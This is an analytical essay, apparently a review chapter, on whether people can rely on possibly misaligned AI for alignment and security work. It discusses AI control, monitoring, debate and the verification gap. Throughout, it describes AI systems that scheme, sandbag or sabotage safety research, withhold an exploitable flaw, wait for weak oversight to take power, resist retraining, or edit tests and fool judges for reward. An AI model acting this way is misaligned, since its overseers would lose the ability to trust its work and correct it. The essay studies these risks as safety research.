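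Companies may find this dependence hard to avoid as AI improves. Christiano compares attempts to suppress influence-seeking systems to an immune system. The defenders need to understand more than the systems they are fighting, so if AIs can outthink people, the defenders have to be largely AIs, and some of those may also be seeking influence. In the most peaceful of his endings, military leaders find that their automated institutions ignore an order. They try to respond, but the response depends on the same kind of system.

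Optimists can answer that the AI that builds a tool doesn't have to operate it. The model could write a monitoring program that runs as ordinary software, or one that uses an older model whose motives worry the company less. A rival company's model could do the job too. Carlsmith makes the related point that competition from well-behaved AIs in the wider economy would make it harder for a rogue AI to gain large amounts of money and influence, but he doubts that safety work should concentrate on this.

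OpenBrain keeps the roles partly separate. Copies of Agent-3 check every line of code for suspicious activity, and they catch Agent-4 even though it is much smarter. When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as if they had been using part of their ability to sabotage the work. The scenario suggests that a weaker model can still monitor a stronger one usefully, at least for a while. Maintenance is a harder problem. If only the newest model understands the monitoring software well enough to repair it, the company will depend on that model when the software breaks.

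### Slow gains and immediate gains

Humans often have to wait for the benefits of AI work, as the backlog of unpatched software flaws shows. But a model and all its copies can use a new permission as soon as it is granted, and a developer can apply a software improvement to every copy almost at once.

The delay can create a dangerous period even if the final balance is acceptable. In the running example, *p* rises from 2 percent to 3 percent over the year. If the company grants the access immediately but takes months to install the patches, *p* first jumps to 3.8 percent, because the access adds its 1.8 points before the patches lower it. *p* still ends the year at 3 percent, but the model has better odds during the months before the patches are installed.

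Faster AI would widen the gap between what AI writes and what people can read. Lermen estimates that 10,000 AI researchers could write about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. A thousand people reading full time could read roughly 100 million words a day. People don't need to read everything an AI writes, but they have to absorb and apply its results before those results can make them stronger.

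The optimists have two good replies. First, if a company installs the patches before granting the access, *p* never rises above 3 percent. The company can also start with its own servers, which it can patch much faster than the rest of the world can patch theirs. Second, gains that spread slowly are hard to take away. A hostile AI would have to undo a fix on millions of computers, while an administrator might be able to cancel the AI's access in one place.

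The AI also depends on people, because it needs electricity, working chips and someone to maintain them. In Lermen's sketch of an unrecoverable failure, people can still cut the power until the AI has automated the maintenance of its data centres and secured its own energy supply. Lermen acknowledges that automating the robotics supply chain would take abilities that current models lack. This gives the overseers a strong advantage for now, but it would protect them less if the AI could keep the support of the people who maintain its data centres by remaining useful to them.

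### Who chooses the moment

A schemer can wait for a good opportunity, so the overseers' average strength may matter less than their strength when they are weakest. Suppose *p* is 1 percent for eleven months of the year but rises to 10 percent for one month after a cyberattack disables the company's monitoring. If a conflict began at a random time, the AI's chance would average 1.75 percent. If the AI can recognise the bad month and act then, its chance is 10 percent. More patches could lower the average but leave this opportunity open.

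Christiano expects an unrecoverable failure to come during a war, a natural disaster, a serious cyberattack or some other period of weakness. A misaligned AI can also gain influence while it waits. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 has no reason to try to escape from its data centre, because as long as it appears aligned, OpenBrain will keep giving it more responsibility, including the design of its successor.

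The AI is less free to choose its moment than this suggests. It may misjudge its chances, and the overseers can also act without warning, by cutting off its access or replacing it before it is ready to act. They can also plan for times when their oversight is weak. For example, the company could automatically reduce the model's permissions whenever the monitoring fails, which might keep *p* close to 1 percent even during the cyberattack. But the company would then lose much of the model's help during an emergency, when its managers would be most tempted to override the rule.

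A schemer might also reveal itself long before it was able to wait for a good opportunity, because an early model could make a clumsy attempt to gain power and alarm everyone. But Christiano thinks that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that persuades them to make expensive changes.

### If the AI never seeks power

People could also lose control to AIs that have no interest in taking it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they need them. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a business needs workers and customers. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on taxes, so they can be less responsive to their citizens. If AI did most of the work, many more institutions could become less dependent on people and less responsive to them.

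No AI has to plan any of this. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that lets AIs decide. People have less reason to learn skills they expect AI to take over, so handing over the next decision becomes easier to justify. Politicians might still vote on every law while relying on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean.

Suppose the model in the running example had no hidden goal. Each month it recommends which research the company should fund, and the recommendations are good. After a few years, the managers still sign the budget, but none of them could put together a different one. The model's good record is accurate evidence of its motives, so better methods for catching schemers wouldn't help. Since there is no conflict, *p* doesn't capture what the managers have lost. A more useful measure would be how many of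 the company's important decisions they could still change if they disliked the results.

It is also less clear that the AI itself has become stronger, since much of the power might go to the companies and governments that own the systems. Kulveit and colleagues recognise this possibility but argue that a great deal of power could pass to the AI systems themselves, because the work would be too fast and complex for people to oversee closely. Most people would lose influence in either case.

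Well-meaning AIs would probably help prevent this if they explained the alternatives and warned people who were becoming too dependent, but people would have to want the warnings and be able to afford to act on them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that every AI could do what its users asked while the incentives around it drifted away from what people want. Carlsmith supports using AI labour but lists a similar concern, which he calls "harmful delegation".

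*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled, or if people slowed it down, they would have more time to notice what they were losing and take back some decisions. But Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to be difficult, because companies that profit from replacing people could use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion.

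A scheming AI could also benefit from the trust that earlier, harmless AIs earned. If a company has let honest models make its decisions for years, it may give their successor the same authority on its first day, before the successor has done any useful work.

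## The case that the safety work will be withheld or worthless

A third group doubts that overseers get something valuable in return for the access they grant, as optimists and critics of dependence both assume they do. A misaligned AI may write excellent software for years and leave its overseers no better at controlling AI, because it has the most reason to spoil the work that would strengthen them most. The humans' gain (*h* in the earlier account) would then be small, however satisfied they were.

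The model in the running example wrote most of the patches and ran alignment experiments. A schemer might not mind writing the patches, but the experiments led to better methods for catching deceptive models, and those methods might catch the schemer too. If the model had written the same patches and run just as many experiments, but none of the experiments had produced anything useful, the company would probably still have been pleased with the year's work.

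### Differential sabotage

Carlsmith uses the term "differential sabotage" for a power-seeking AI spoiling safety work more than other work, such as research that makes AI more capable, because it doesn't want its overseers to succeed at safety. Sandbagging is particularly hard to notice because it leaves no flaw for a reviewer to find. The model may propose only sound experiments and report every result honestly while withholding its best ideas.

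An honest model could easily be brilliant at security and mediocre at alignment, so the company couldn't infer from that gap that its model was holding back. Alignment is a young field, and Carlsmith points out that it has few examples of good work to train on and few experts who can give feedback. Suppose the model succeeds at 90 percent of its security tasks and 10 percent of its alignment projects. If human alignment researchers also succeed about 10 percent of the time, the model's rate would look normal, and the company couldn't tell that it could have managed 40 percent.

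An AI that can design and interpret neuroscience experiments should normally be able to do similar experiments on AI models. Carlsmith warns that this inference is weaker for a schemer, which can make one of two equally difficult fields look harder by underperforming in it. A developer could instead treat an unexplained gap in performance as a warning sign. For example, it might give the model the same programming task twice, described once as safety research and once as ordinary product work. Worse results on the safety version would be suspicious, but equal results would prove little if the model had recognised the test. *How hard a problem is alignment?* reports that misaligned models have shown sandbagging and sabotage on alignment coding tasks, though developers can't infer from this how often to expect such behaviour from a model they trained normally.

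Deliberate sabotage also calls for stricter review than honest error. Carlsmith compares an employee who wants a good performance review with one who wants the company to fail. A manager can catch the first by offering an easy chance to cheat for praise, but the second would pass up the praise to keep a more important flaw hidden. Reviewers in physics and biology are good at finding mistakes, but they have rarely had to deal with colleagues who sabotage the work on purpose.

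It is less obvious that a schemer would want to spoil safety research *more* than capabilities research. A more capable successor with different goals could be as dangerous to the schemer as to the humans. The fictional CoCo-Q, for example, had little reason to expect any benefit from CoCo-R. Such a schemer might want to slow capabilities research too. It might even want some alignment research to succeed, since it would need to solve the same problem to build a successor that shared its goals. But capabilities research usually has clearer measures of success, so it is harder to spoil without anyone noticing. A schemer that wanted to hold back both could therefore end up mainly holding back safety research.

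### What training can force out of an unwilling model

In *The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis* (2023), Carlsmith considers a more exact form of Shulman's argument that training would make it hard for an AI to keep producing useless work. The hypothesis is that, with rare exceptions, overseers can use existing training methods to get a model to do a task if the model is capable of the task and not wildly superhuman, and they can check whether it has done the task. Carlsmith was unsure whether this was true, but thought humans would be in a substantively better position if it was.

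The hypothesis is interesting when it concerns a model that has the knowledge to do a task but would prefer not to show it. If "capable" just means that a little training would get the model to do the task, the hypothesis is true by definition.

Training is most reliable when people can demonstrate the task. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* gives the example of a model that hides its skill at chess. If developers train it on grandmasters' moves, it should play at grandmaster level, provided it is capable of that, but they still won't know whether it could have beaten every grandmaster. Training an AI this way to match the best human alignment researchers would require complete demonstrations of how to solve the hard problems, and those researchers have left few. The best approach for an AI may also differ from the best approach for a person, so imitating people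 might not bring out its full ability.

When nobody can demonstrate a task, developers have to wait for the model to make a good attempt and then reward it. If it never makes one, they have nothing to reward. For instance, they can see that the model has failed to break into a test computer, but they can't show it what it should have done.

However, the model takes a risk by holding back. It may not know which tasks its overseers can already do, especially if they have help from other AIs that it can't coordinate with. If it deliberately fails a task they can demonstrate, they can train it on the correct answer, and this training might alter the motives it was trying to protect. A cautious schemer might therefore do its best on most checkable tasks. Carlsmith observes that the model's uncertainty would then do more to prevent sandbagging than the power of training would. This protection could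 weaken if the model learned more about what its overseers can do.

If the hypothesis holds, the benefits can accumulate. Overseers get honest work on tasks they can check unaided, and some of that work helps them check harder tasks, which the AI then also has to do properly. This can continue only as long as each round of help makes the next round checkable.

The exceptions could still be dangerous. Suppose the model has found 50 flaws in the company's servers and reports 49. The engineers can confirm that those 49 flaws are real and that the patches work, but they can't confirm that the model has reported every flaw it can find unless they can already rule out sandbagging. If the model needs only one flaw to escape, its chance of winning a conflict (*p*) may hardly fall. So a schemer could undermine even the patches, the optimists' best example, by withholding the one flaw it needed.

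Redwood Research is "highly uncertain" about how hard it will be to prevent sandbagging. It expects training to remove sandbagging easily in some areas and sees little hope in others, but it thinks careful countermeasures would substantially lower the overall risk. It considers underperformance especially harmful in some areas, including safety research.

### The ordering objection

Other critics think the plan goes wrong before anyone checks the work. In *The Compendium* (2024), Leahy, Alfour and colleagues argue that it has an "ordering error", because people need alignment before they can use AIs safely and effectively. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, they complain that plans to align AI step by step never include the work that alignment requires. They say proponents assume the problem will be solved at some point, but explain only that unaligned AIs will help.

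A company might use each model to align the next. It would then trust the third model because the second aligned it, and the second because the first aligned it, but this reasoning gives the company no evidence about the first. If the first model is a schemer, the alignment of every later model depends on an AI that would prefer the work to fail.

The objection is weaker for work that people can check independently, such as a mathematical proof. Carlsmith also denies that the plan is circular for alignment research that people can judge only by thinking about it. He points out that engineers could build an AI that automates physics without doing much physics themselves. Similarly, they might use ordinary experiments to build an AI that can do the difficult conceptual work. This comparison is a good answer to the claim that the plan is impossible in principle. But a misaligned AI doing alignment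 research might have a reason to want the wrong answer, which an AI doing physics usually would not.

A more practical reply is that developers can align early AI systems well enough by trial and error. Anthropic has published a version of this view, in which developers don't need deep breakthroughs or a full understanding of what they are doing. They train a model, test it, and try again if it looks misaligned. However, they largely give up on confident, principled arguments that a system is safe. Reusing the same tests can also favour models that happen to get past them.

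The success of trial and error depends heavily on how good the developer's training already is. Suppose the tests catch 90 percent of misaligned models and never reject an aligned one, and the developer keeps training new models until one passes. If half of all training runs produce a misaligned model, the chance that the one that passes is misaligned is:

(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9 percent

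If 95 percent of training runs produce a misaligned model, the same tests still leave about a 66 percent chance of ending up with one. These numbers are invented and assume that the tests stay equally good each time, but they show why the ordering objection is partly right. Tests can much improve the results of a fairly good training method, but a developer with a bad method would probably still end up with a schemer.

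*Six Thoughts on AI Safety* supports using AI for safety research and predicts that AI's role in that research will grow, but it questions the simpler plan of building an expert AI scientist, having it solve alignment, and then deploying safe AI.

### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, leading figures at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), are much more pessimistic. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) argues that many of the problems relevant to aligning a superintelligence don't naturally appear in weaker, safer AIs, so researchers would have to solve them on the first critical try. An honest AI could therefore do years of good safety research on current models and still leave people unprepared for a superintelligence.

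MIRI also expects training to produce the wrong goals. It compares training to evolution, which favoured people who ate well but gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste reliably led people to good food until they learned to make junk food. Training might similarly give an AI goals that match what its developers want only until the AI becomes capable enough to satisfy those goals in some other way.

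By then it may be too late to correct the goals. An AI that pursues one outcome will treat retraining towards another as an obstacle, since the retrained AI would no longer work towards the first. MIRI doesn't think this requires a human-like survival instinct. The chess program Stockfish changes its tactics whenever an opponent gets in its way, and a more general AI that pursued its goals as persistently could treat its developers as opponents.

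Together, these claims imply that AI can do little to help with the central problem. A weak AI can't show researchers what they need to fix, and one strong enough to do so may stop them from fixing it. MIRI's research leadership put the chance of human extinction above 90 percent if governments don't respond aggressively and soon.

Yudkowsky has also argued that an AI that understands its situation can deceive people through its behaviour, even about how intelligent it is, so they can't learn from behaviour alone what it wants to hide. The hypothesis about checkable tasks challenges part of this claim, because a test that forces an AI to do its best would reveal some of its abilities, though it would reveal much less about its motives.

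Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares current alignment work to alchemy. According to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 11*, that chapter, "An Alchemy, Not a Science", considers whether people could just direct AI to solve the problem for them. The alchemists failed because they lacked nuclear physics, and working harder would not have helped. One answer is that alignment looks more like building an army that won't stage a coup. Officers can test whether soldiers usually obey, and they know roughly why soldiers might rebel. They mainly struggle to predict how the army will behave in a crisis it has never faced. Yudkowsky and Soares's supporters can reply that people already know a lot about controlling soldiers, so the army comparison assumes what it needs to prove.

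Evidence from current systems can't easily settle this dispute. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) found that AI agents could significantly reduce failures that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception and sycophancy. This counts against the idea that safety research done by AIs is bound to be useless, but MIRI is mainly worried about failures that nobody can measure yet.

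As of early 2024, Yudkowsky and Soares wanted humanity to put off technical work on alignment, find ways to make people more intelligent, and leave the problem to those people. Carlsmith supports careful research on human enhancement, which might produce cleverer researchers who already have human values. But he expects this to take a long time, which would require a sustained halt in AI development. He thinks it would be "extremely foolish" to give up on AI labour before anyone has seriously tried to use it.

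### Worthless research without sabotage

Some critics expect the safety work to fail even if the AI isn't trying to spoil it. They worry most about research that looks good but is wrong, which they call "slop".

Suppose a company asks its best model how to align a superintelligence. The model writes a long and convincing proposal, built around an idea the research team already likes. The researchers can't test it on a superintelligence without building one, so they ask the model to look for problems. It finds several and suggests fixes. Another team examines the model and correctly concludes that it isn't scheming. The company then follows the proposal, which doesn't work.

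The safety work could be worthless because it is much easier to find an argument that persuades a particular group of researchers than to solve the problem. Asking for criticism may only produce more persuasive arguments, and even a perfect lie detector wouldn't help if the model believed what it wrote. Organisations can also ruin good advice, for example by adopting a simplified version that leaves out the part that mattered.

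These critics think such failures are more likely than a successful plot by an early AI. Even if early AIs had a 10 percent chance of scheming successfully, most of the danger could lie in the other 90 percent of cases, where people survive the early AIs but then rely on their bad advice to build a much stronger one. The problem may also recur, because each generation of AI has to help align the next, and good advice about one generation isn't enough if the advice about its successor is wrong.

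People who work on controlling potentially misaligned AIs reply that preventing early schemers from escaping or sabotaging research is clearly worthwhile. They treat getting good research out of an honest AI as a separate problem that may need other techniques. This is a reasonable defence, but in making it they concede that control alone won't make the research good. The critics' ranking of the two dangers depends on how much of the research people can test on weaker systems. If people can test most of it, they should find much of the slop before relying on it.

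### The price of leaving alignment to an unwilling AI

A misaligned AI's safety work may be worthless or sabotaged, so developers need a good reason to rely on it. They might have one if the safety problem is too hard for unaided humans, if it needs far more work than human researchers can supply, or if researchers can make fast enough progress only by experimenting on advanced AIs with AI help.

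These reasons favour different kinds of work. If humans aren't clever enough to solve the problem, developers need an unwilling AI to do original theory, where they would find it hardest to tell an honest effort from a poor one. If developers mainly need more labour, a very large number of fairly ordinary experiments might be enough. A field with a thousand times as many human researchers would need a schemer much less.

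Waiting for AI help carries its own risk, because adding researchers doesn't speed up some of the work. If any successful approach to alignment takes 30 years of continuous thought, ten thousand people who each start their own approach will still need 30 years. AIs might think much faster than people, which would shorten the wait, but they couldn't equally speed up slow experiments or human decisions. If developers start late and the problem is very difficult, they may learn this too late to coordinate a halt. By then, the leading company may also be less willing to spend money on safety than the company that made the plan.

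Another obvious objection is that overseers would be giving a crucial job to an AI that may not want it done. A company wouldn't normally ask a suspected embezzler to design its accounting controls, even if he were the best accountant available. It might still ask him to find errors in controls that other people had designed, since they could check each error he reported. Similarly, if humans do alignment research before they need the AI, it is easier to have the AI look for errors in their work.

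### Whether the AI would have a reason to sabotage

Much of the case for sabotage assumes that an AI good enough to do alignment research would also be a schemer. Carlsmith doubts that such an AI would need a long-term goal and questions how well it would need to understand its own situation, both of which scheming requires. An AI that studies another model's internal workings might need to know a lot about neural networks but very little about its own place in the company.

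Some people who expect any AI capable of serious science to scheme argue that, once it reaches the level of the best humans, it will reflect on what it really wants and discover that this isn't what humans want. Carlsmith notes that such arguments imply strong predictions about which kinds of science an AI could do without scheming. People can compare these predictions with what AIs turn out to be able to do, but only if they can tell which AIs are scheming.

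An AI that seeks approval could produce impressive but empty research even if it has no long-term goal. One proposed remedy is to satisfy an AI's unintended preferences when they are easy to satisfy. If the AI wants high scores, for example, developers could give it a nearly perfect score for every task unless they catch it undermining their control. They could do this without negotiating a formal deal or changing the version of the model that people use.

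This might help because an AI that is sure of a high score has less reason to fake a result in research that nobody can easily check. In the same way, a hungry dog will do tricks for food while its owner is watching but may raid the kitchen once the owner leaves, and a dog that has eaten has less reason to do so. If the AI also has some wish to be helpful, that wish can have more influence on its work.

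The arrangement could also make an AI less inclined to seize power. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 1, a failed one at 0, and cooperation at 0.99 if its developers keep their promise. If it thinks there is a 90 percent chance they will, seizing power is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above about 89 percent (0.99 × 0.9). If it thinks the chance they will is only 30 percent, that threshold falls to about 30 percent. Developers therefore have to keep their promises even in tests, or the AI may not believe the offer when it matters.

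The approach could reduce an AI's effort, since it would get nearly the same reward for mediocre work as for good work. A bonus for better results would encourage more effort, but it would also restore some of the incentive to fake results that are hard to check. Developers could measure the loss of effort on easier tasks and might be able to train it away, although the training could also make the AI harder to satisfy.

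Finding out what an AI wants is also difficult. In an informal trial, someone offered Claude Opus 4.6 a choice between a charitable donation and a chance of getting whatever cheap thing it most wanted. The model denied having hidden preferences of this kind. That might be true, or it might have learned that developers disapprove of them.

The policy could backfire if the AI also has a more ambitious goal. Suppose 90 percent of its motivation is a wish for high scores and 10 percent is a wish for lasting power. Once it is sure of the scores, it may act mostly on its wish for power, though it would still want to avoid being caught and losing its reward. A schemer would also have good reason to claim that it only wanted high scores.

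## Whether checking work is easier than doing it

Overseers who can't tell what an AI's goals are may still be able to tell whether its work is good. If they can do this reliably and without much effort, they can keep using the work even if they stop trusting the AI. How much of the work they can keep using depends on the generation-verification gap, which is how much easier it is to check work than to produce it. The gap is very large for some tasks and may not exist for others.

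### Three clear cases

Confirming that 83 × 97 makes 8,051 is easier than finding those two prime numbers from 8,051 alone. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives a larger example, the product of two 1,000-digit primes. Finding the primes from their product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed answer takes a split second, and internet security depends on this difference. If an AI found the primes, its overseers could check them by multiplying, whatever the AI's motives. But they would not learn how it found them, and an AI that could factor such numbers could also break a lot of encryption.

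A proof-checking program such as Lean can confirm every step of a proof, but not that the proof is about the right statement. Suppose an engineer wants a program that sorts lists, but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. An AI could supply a program that always returns an empty list, along with a valid proof that it meets the specification, because an empty list counts as being in order. The engineer also has to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input. That missing requirement is easy to notice for sorting, but specifying everything a large system must do can take as much work as writing the software. If the AI also writes the formal statement, people have to read it and judge whether it is the right one. A proof can also be valid without anyone understanding it.

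Tests of a software patch cover only the cases somebody tried. Suppose a patch fixes a login page but also lets in anyone who enters one particular 64-bit number. A million random tests would have about a 1 in 18 trillion chance of hitting that number. Reading the code would be a better way to find the backdoor if the patch is short. The tests also need protection. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that AI systems often cheat in slightly misconfigured training environments, for example by editing test cases so that they always pass. Overseers therefore need to keep the tests where the AI can't change them, and include some it has never seen.

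### What complexity theory settles

The formal version of whether checking is easier than doing is the question of whether P equals NP. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a "yes" answer that quickly, given suitable evidence. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that NP contains problems outside P, which would mean that some answers can be checked quickly but not found quickly.

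A stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, held that the time needed to solve a logic puzzle called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. In 3-SAT, a solver has to make a long list of simple conditions true at the same time. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a proof checked in Lean. Anthropic published a separate refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, the same month. P versus NP is still open, so solving these puzzles may still be much harder than checking a solution.

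Neither question has much bearing on whether people can check an AI's research. Both are about how hard it is to solve problems whose answers are easy to check, and much research doesn't produce answers like that. If someone proved that P equals NP and found a practical method for solving all these problems, people could still check the answers as they do now, and they would need less help from AI.

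In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) add that an AI's advantage over people probably comes less from raw computation than from what it has learned about the world. An AI might recommend a drug because it has noticed a pattern across millions of patients. Its overseers wouldn't know the pattern, and no theorem about computing time could show them whether it is real.

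### Christiano, Yudkowsky and Wentworth

In *AGI Ruin*, MIRI's June 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, Yudkowsky argues that people can't inspect a powerful AI's output and determine whether its consequences will be good. He says the AI considers options that people would never think of, and its plans rely on facts that people don't know. He compares them to someone in the thirteenth century who sees the design of an air conditioner and still can't understand why the air comes out cold. If people could foresee everything an AI's plan would do, he argues, the AI would have to be much weaker than they are in that field. He concludes that people can't check in advance any output that is powerful enough to save the world.

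Christiano replied two weeks later in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He called this claim probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because verification in research and development is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". For example, a mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one. Physicists can confirm that a theory explains their data far more easily than they can invent the theory, and a customer can test a computer chip without knowing how to design it.

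The air conditioner example partly supports both of them. Someone from the thirteenth century could check that the machine worked by feeling the room get colder, but they couldn't tell whether the coolant was poisonous. People can often confirm that work has the effect they wanted, but it is harder to rule out effects they didn't think of. Such effects are much easier to hide in a plan to reorganise a country's power grid than in a ten-line patch.

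John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objects to the general claim that verification is easier, using a counterexample from computing. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no method can determine for every possible program whether it will stop. Everyday experience may also make checking seem easier than it is, because people tend to outsource work that they know how to judge.

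Christiano's supporters reply that overseers don't have to judge every possible program. If an AI hands them one they can't follow, they can send it back and ask for a simpler one. Many websites already limit what users can submit because it is hard to tell whether arbitrary web code is harmless. They accept only a format that allows links and bold text but not programs. A company could likewise accept only short patches in a restricted programming language, though it would have to turn down some good work that was too complicated to check.

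This helps less if the AI is trying to produce work that looks simple but has a hidden flaw. Even honest mistakes can go unnoticed for years. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ, and mathematicians accepted it until one of them found the error eleven years later. Reviewers of scientific papers also don't usually need to catch every error, and few people would consider themselves competent to review if missing one meant death.

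Once somebody had found the error in Kempe's proof, however, other mathematicians could confirm it by looking at one step. This suggests having one AI write the software and another search for flaws, so that people check only the flaws it reports. Contests for innocent-looking malicious code have produced tricks that are hard to spot but, according to Christiano's supporters, fairly easy to recognise once someone explains them. Wentworth's side answers that if people couldn't recognise a trick even with an explanation, nobody would know about it. Juries also often get things wrong even after lawyers have pointed out the weaknesses in each other's cases.

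In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth later guessed that he and Christiano disagree mainly because Christiano believes checking solutions is generally easy, not merely easier than finding them. Overseers who want to rely on an AI's work need this stronger claim to be true. If a treatment took a thousand years to discover and fifty years to check, checking would be much easier than discovery but still too slow for a company that had to decide within six months.

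### Research people can measure, test or only think about

Carlsmith divides research into three classes by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, they check whether a precise measurement improved, such as how accurately a model predicts text. In "normal science", they use experiments and mathematics to judge whether an explanation fits the data and what else it predicts. In "conceptual research", such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, they mostly have to think and argue, because they can't test the answer before they need it.

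Whether work counts as conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense doesn't depend on how original it is. He wouldn't count Einstein's theory of relativity, although it was a conceptual breakthrough, because physicists could check the mathematics and test the predictions.

Alignment research includes work with measurable results, normal science, and conceptual research. A team can measure whether it has reduced how often a model flatters its users. It can test whether part of a network produces a false answer by altering that part and seeing whether the answer changes. But nobody can test an argument that a planned superintelligence would be safe without building one. Carlsmith considers people's record of judging normal science fairly strong and their record with conceptual research much weaker, since experts in fields like philosophy still disagree about the main questions.

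A score can improve without any improvement in the behaviour people care about. Carlsmith cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which training penalised a model for showing bad intentions in its written reasoning. The model learned to hide its intentions but kept cheating. A schemer that had to reduce a deception score could deliberately lower the score without reducing the deception. Overseers would need other measurements that the AI hadn't had a chance to work around.

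The consequences of a mistake also differ. If an AI's flawed research ruins an attempt to make a model more capable, the company loses some time and money but can try again, whereas it may not get a second attempt if it deploys a dangerous model because it accepted a flawed argument.

### Judging the work or the worker

Carlsmith also distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. To judge a physics textbook, a reader could check its claims or find out who wrote it and how carefully other physicists reviewed it. People usually combine the two. A detective might believe a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because the suspect seems unlikely to have invented such a good story. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence if it came from a superintelligence, which would be more capable of inventing it.

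Overseers can study how an AI's behaviour on easy tasks carries over to harder ones. For example, they could train it on simple physics problems and see how well it does on intermediate problems, whose answers they also know. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on advanced problems that they can't check. Carlsmith points out that this doesn't work on a schemer, which could answer the simple and intermediate problems honestly and sabotage the advanced ones.

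Overseers who know less about an AI have to rely more on examining its work. They may need scalable oversight, which uses AI assistance to help people judge work they could not judge alone. Carlsmith isn't sure how far such methods can go. He doubts that a huge team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if AIs divided the evaluation into small tasks and debated the difficult points in front of them.

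### How debate works

The main form of scalable oversight is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. One AI, the proposer, gives an answer and breaks the case for it into smaller claims. A second AI, the critic, picks a claim it considers false. The proposer breaks that claim down further, and the two continue until they reach a claim that a person can judge directly. If that claim is false, the critic wins. Training rewards the winner, so the critic should learn to find real errors and the proposer to avoid making them.

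The judge may have to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) analyse a version of debate in which the proposer writes out every step of a computation and the critic points to one step that doesn't follow. For a computation with *s* simple logical steps, the judge needs to read at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits. For about a million steps, that is 23 bits: 20 to identify the step, one for its result and two for its inputs.

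That theorem assumes an all-powerful critic that can always find the error, but a real critic may not be able to. A dishonest proposer could split its case into a thousand claims such that only one is false and neither AI can tell which. The critic might then know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to show the judge where the error is. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

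*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes that the critic estimate how likely each claim is to be true, instead of having to identify the false one. This solves the problem if the conclusion is stable, meaning that small errors in the supporting claims don't change it.

Li and colleagues found a simpler set of rules for the same kinds of problem. In their example, a proposer says that most of the 99 papers on a subject support its view, and lists 66 that it says do. If there is no majority, at most 49 papers support the view, so at least 17 of the 66 are falsely listed. A critic that checks one of the 66 at random has about a one in four chance of exposing a lie, and after ten random checks the chance is about 95 percent.

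Now suppose the proposer says that only 50 of the 99 papers support it. A single false claim would overturn the majority, and the critic might have to check all 50 papers to find it. Under the new rules, the proposer loses if the critic shows that the argument is too fragile, so the proposer has to offer arguments that would survive a few mistakes.

Exposing a lie takes more debates when each paper's reliability depends on another argument of the same kind. If there are three such levels and the critic has a one in four chance at each, the critic has a 1 in 64 chance of exposing the lie in a single debate. About 190 debates would give a 95 percent chance of exposing it, which is still far less work than checking all 970,000 or so claims at the bottom level. Li and colleagues also proved that no other debate rules can do substantially better if they use human judgement only as a source of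 answers and assume nothing about how people reach them.

These rules work poorly for an argument in which every step is necessary. If the case for a new model's safety depends on each of its 99 steps, the critic can object that it is too fragile even if every step is true. The proposer would have to find several independent reasons for the same conclusion, and those reasons may not exist.

Human judges also make mistakes, and Lechner and colleagues show that training can multiply them. They construct cases in which an AI learning from a perfect judge makes at most *d* mistakes, but *k* wrong verdicts force it to make a number of mistakes proportional to *d* × *k*. If *d* is 20, ten wrong verdicts could lead to mistakes on the order of 200. Wrong labels don't have to multiply mistakes this way in ordinary learning from labelled examples. This is a worst-case result, and debate may usually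 do better, but it shows that a judge who is nearly always right may not be good enough.

### Debate in experiments

Debate seems to help most when the critic can spot errors the judge misses and the judge checks its objections. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested weaker AI models as judges of stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. Adding a critic improved the judgements in three of five pairings of models, where judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing to the critic's first response, so one good critique may be enough.

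Training on a judge's verdicts can also teach an AI to fool the judge. In the Google DeepMind study *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model soon learned tricks such as inserting comments that impersonated the judge. By 60 percent of the way through training, it did this in almost every answer, and its accuracy was falling while its reward rose. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent instead of 72.6 percent and fell much less afterwards. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 percent, so adding the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap.

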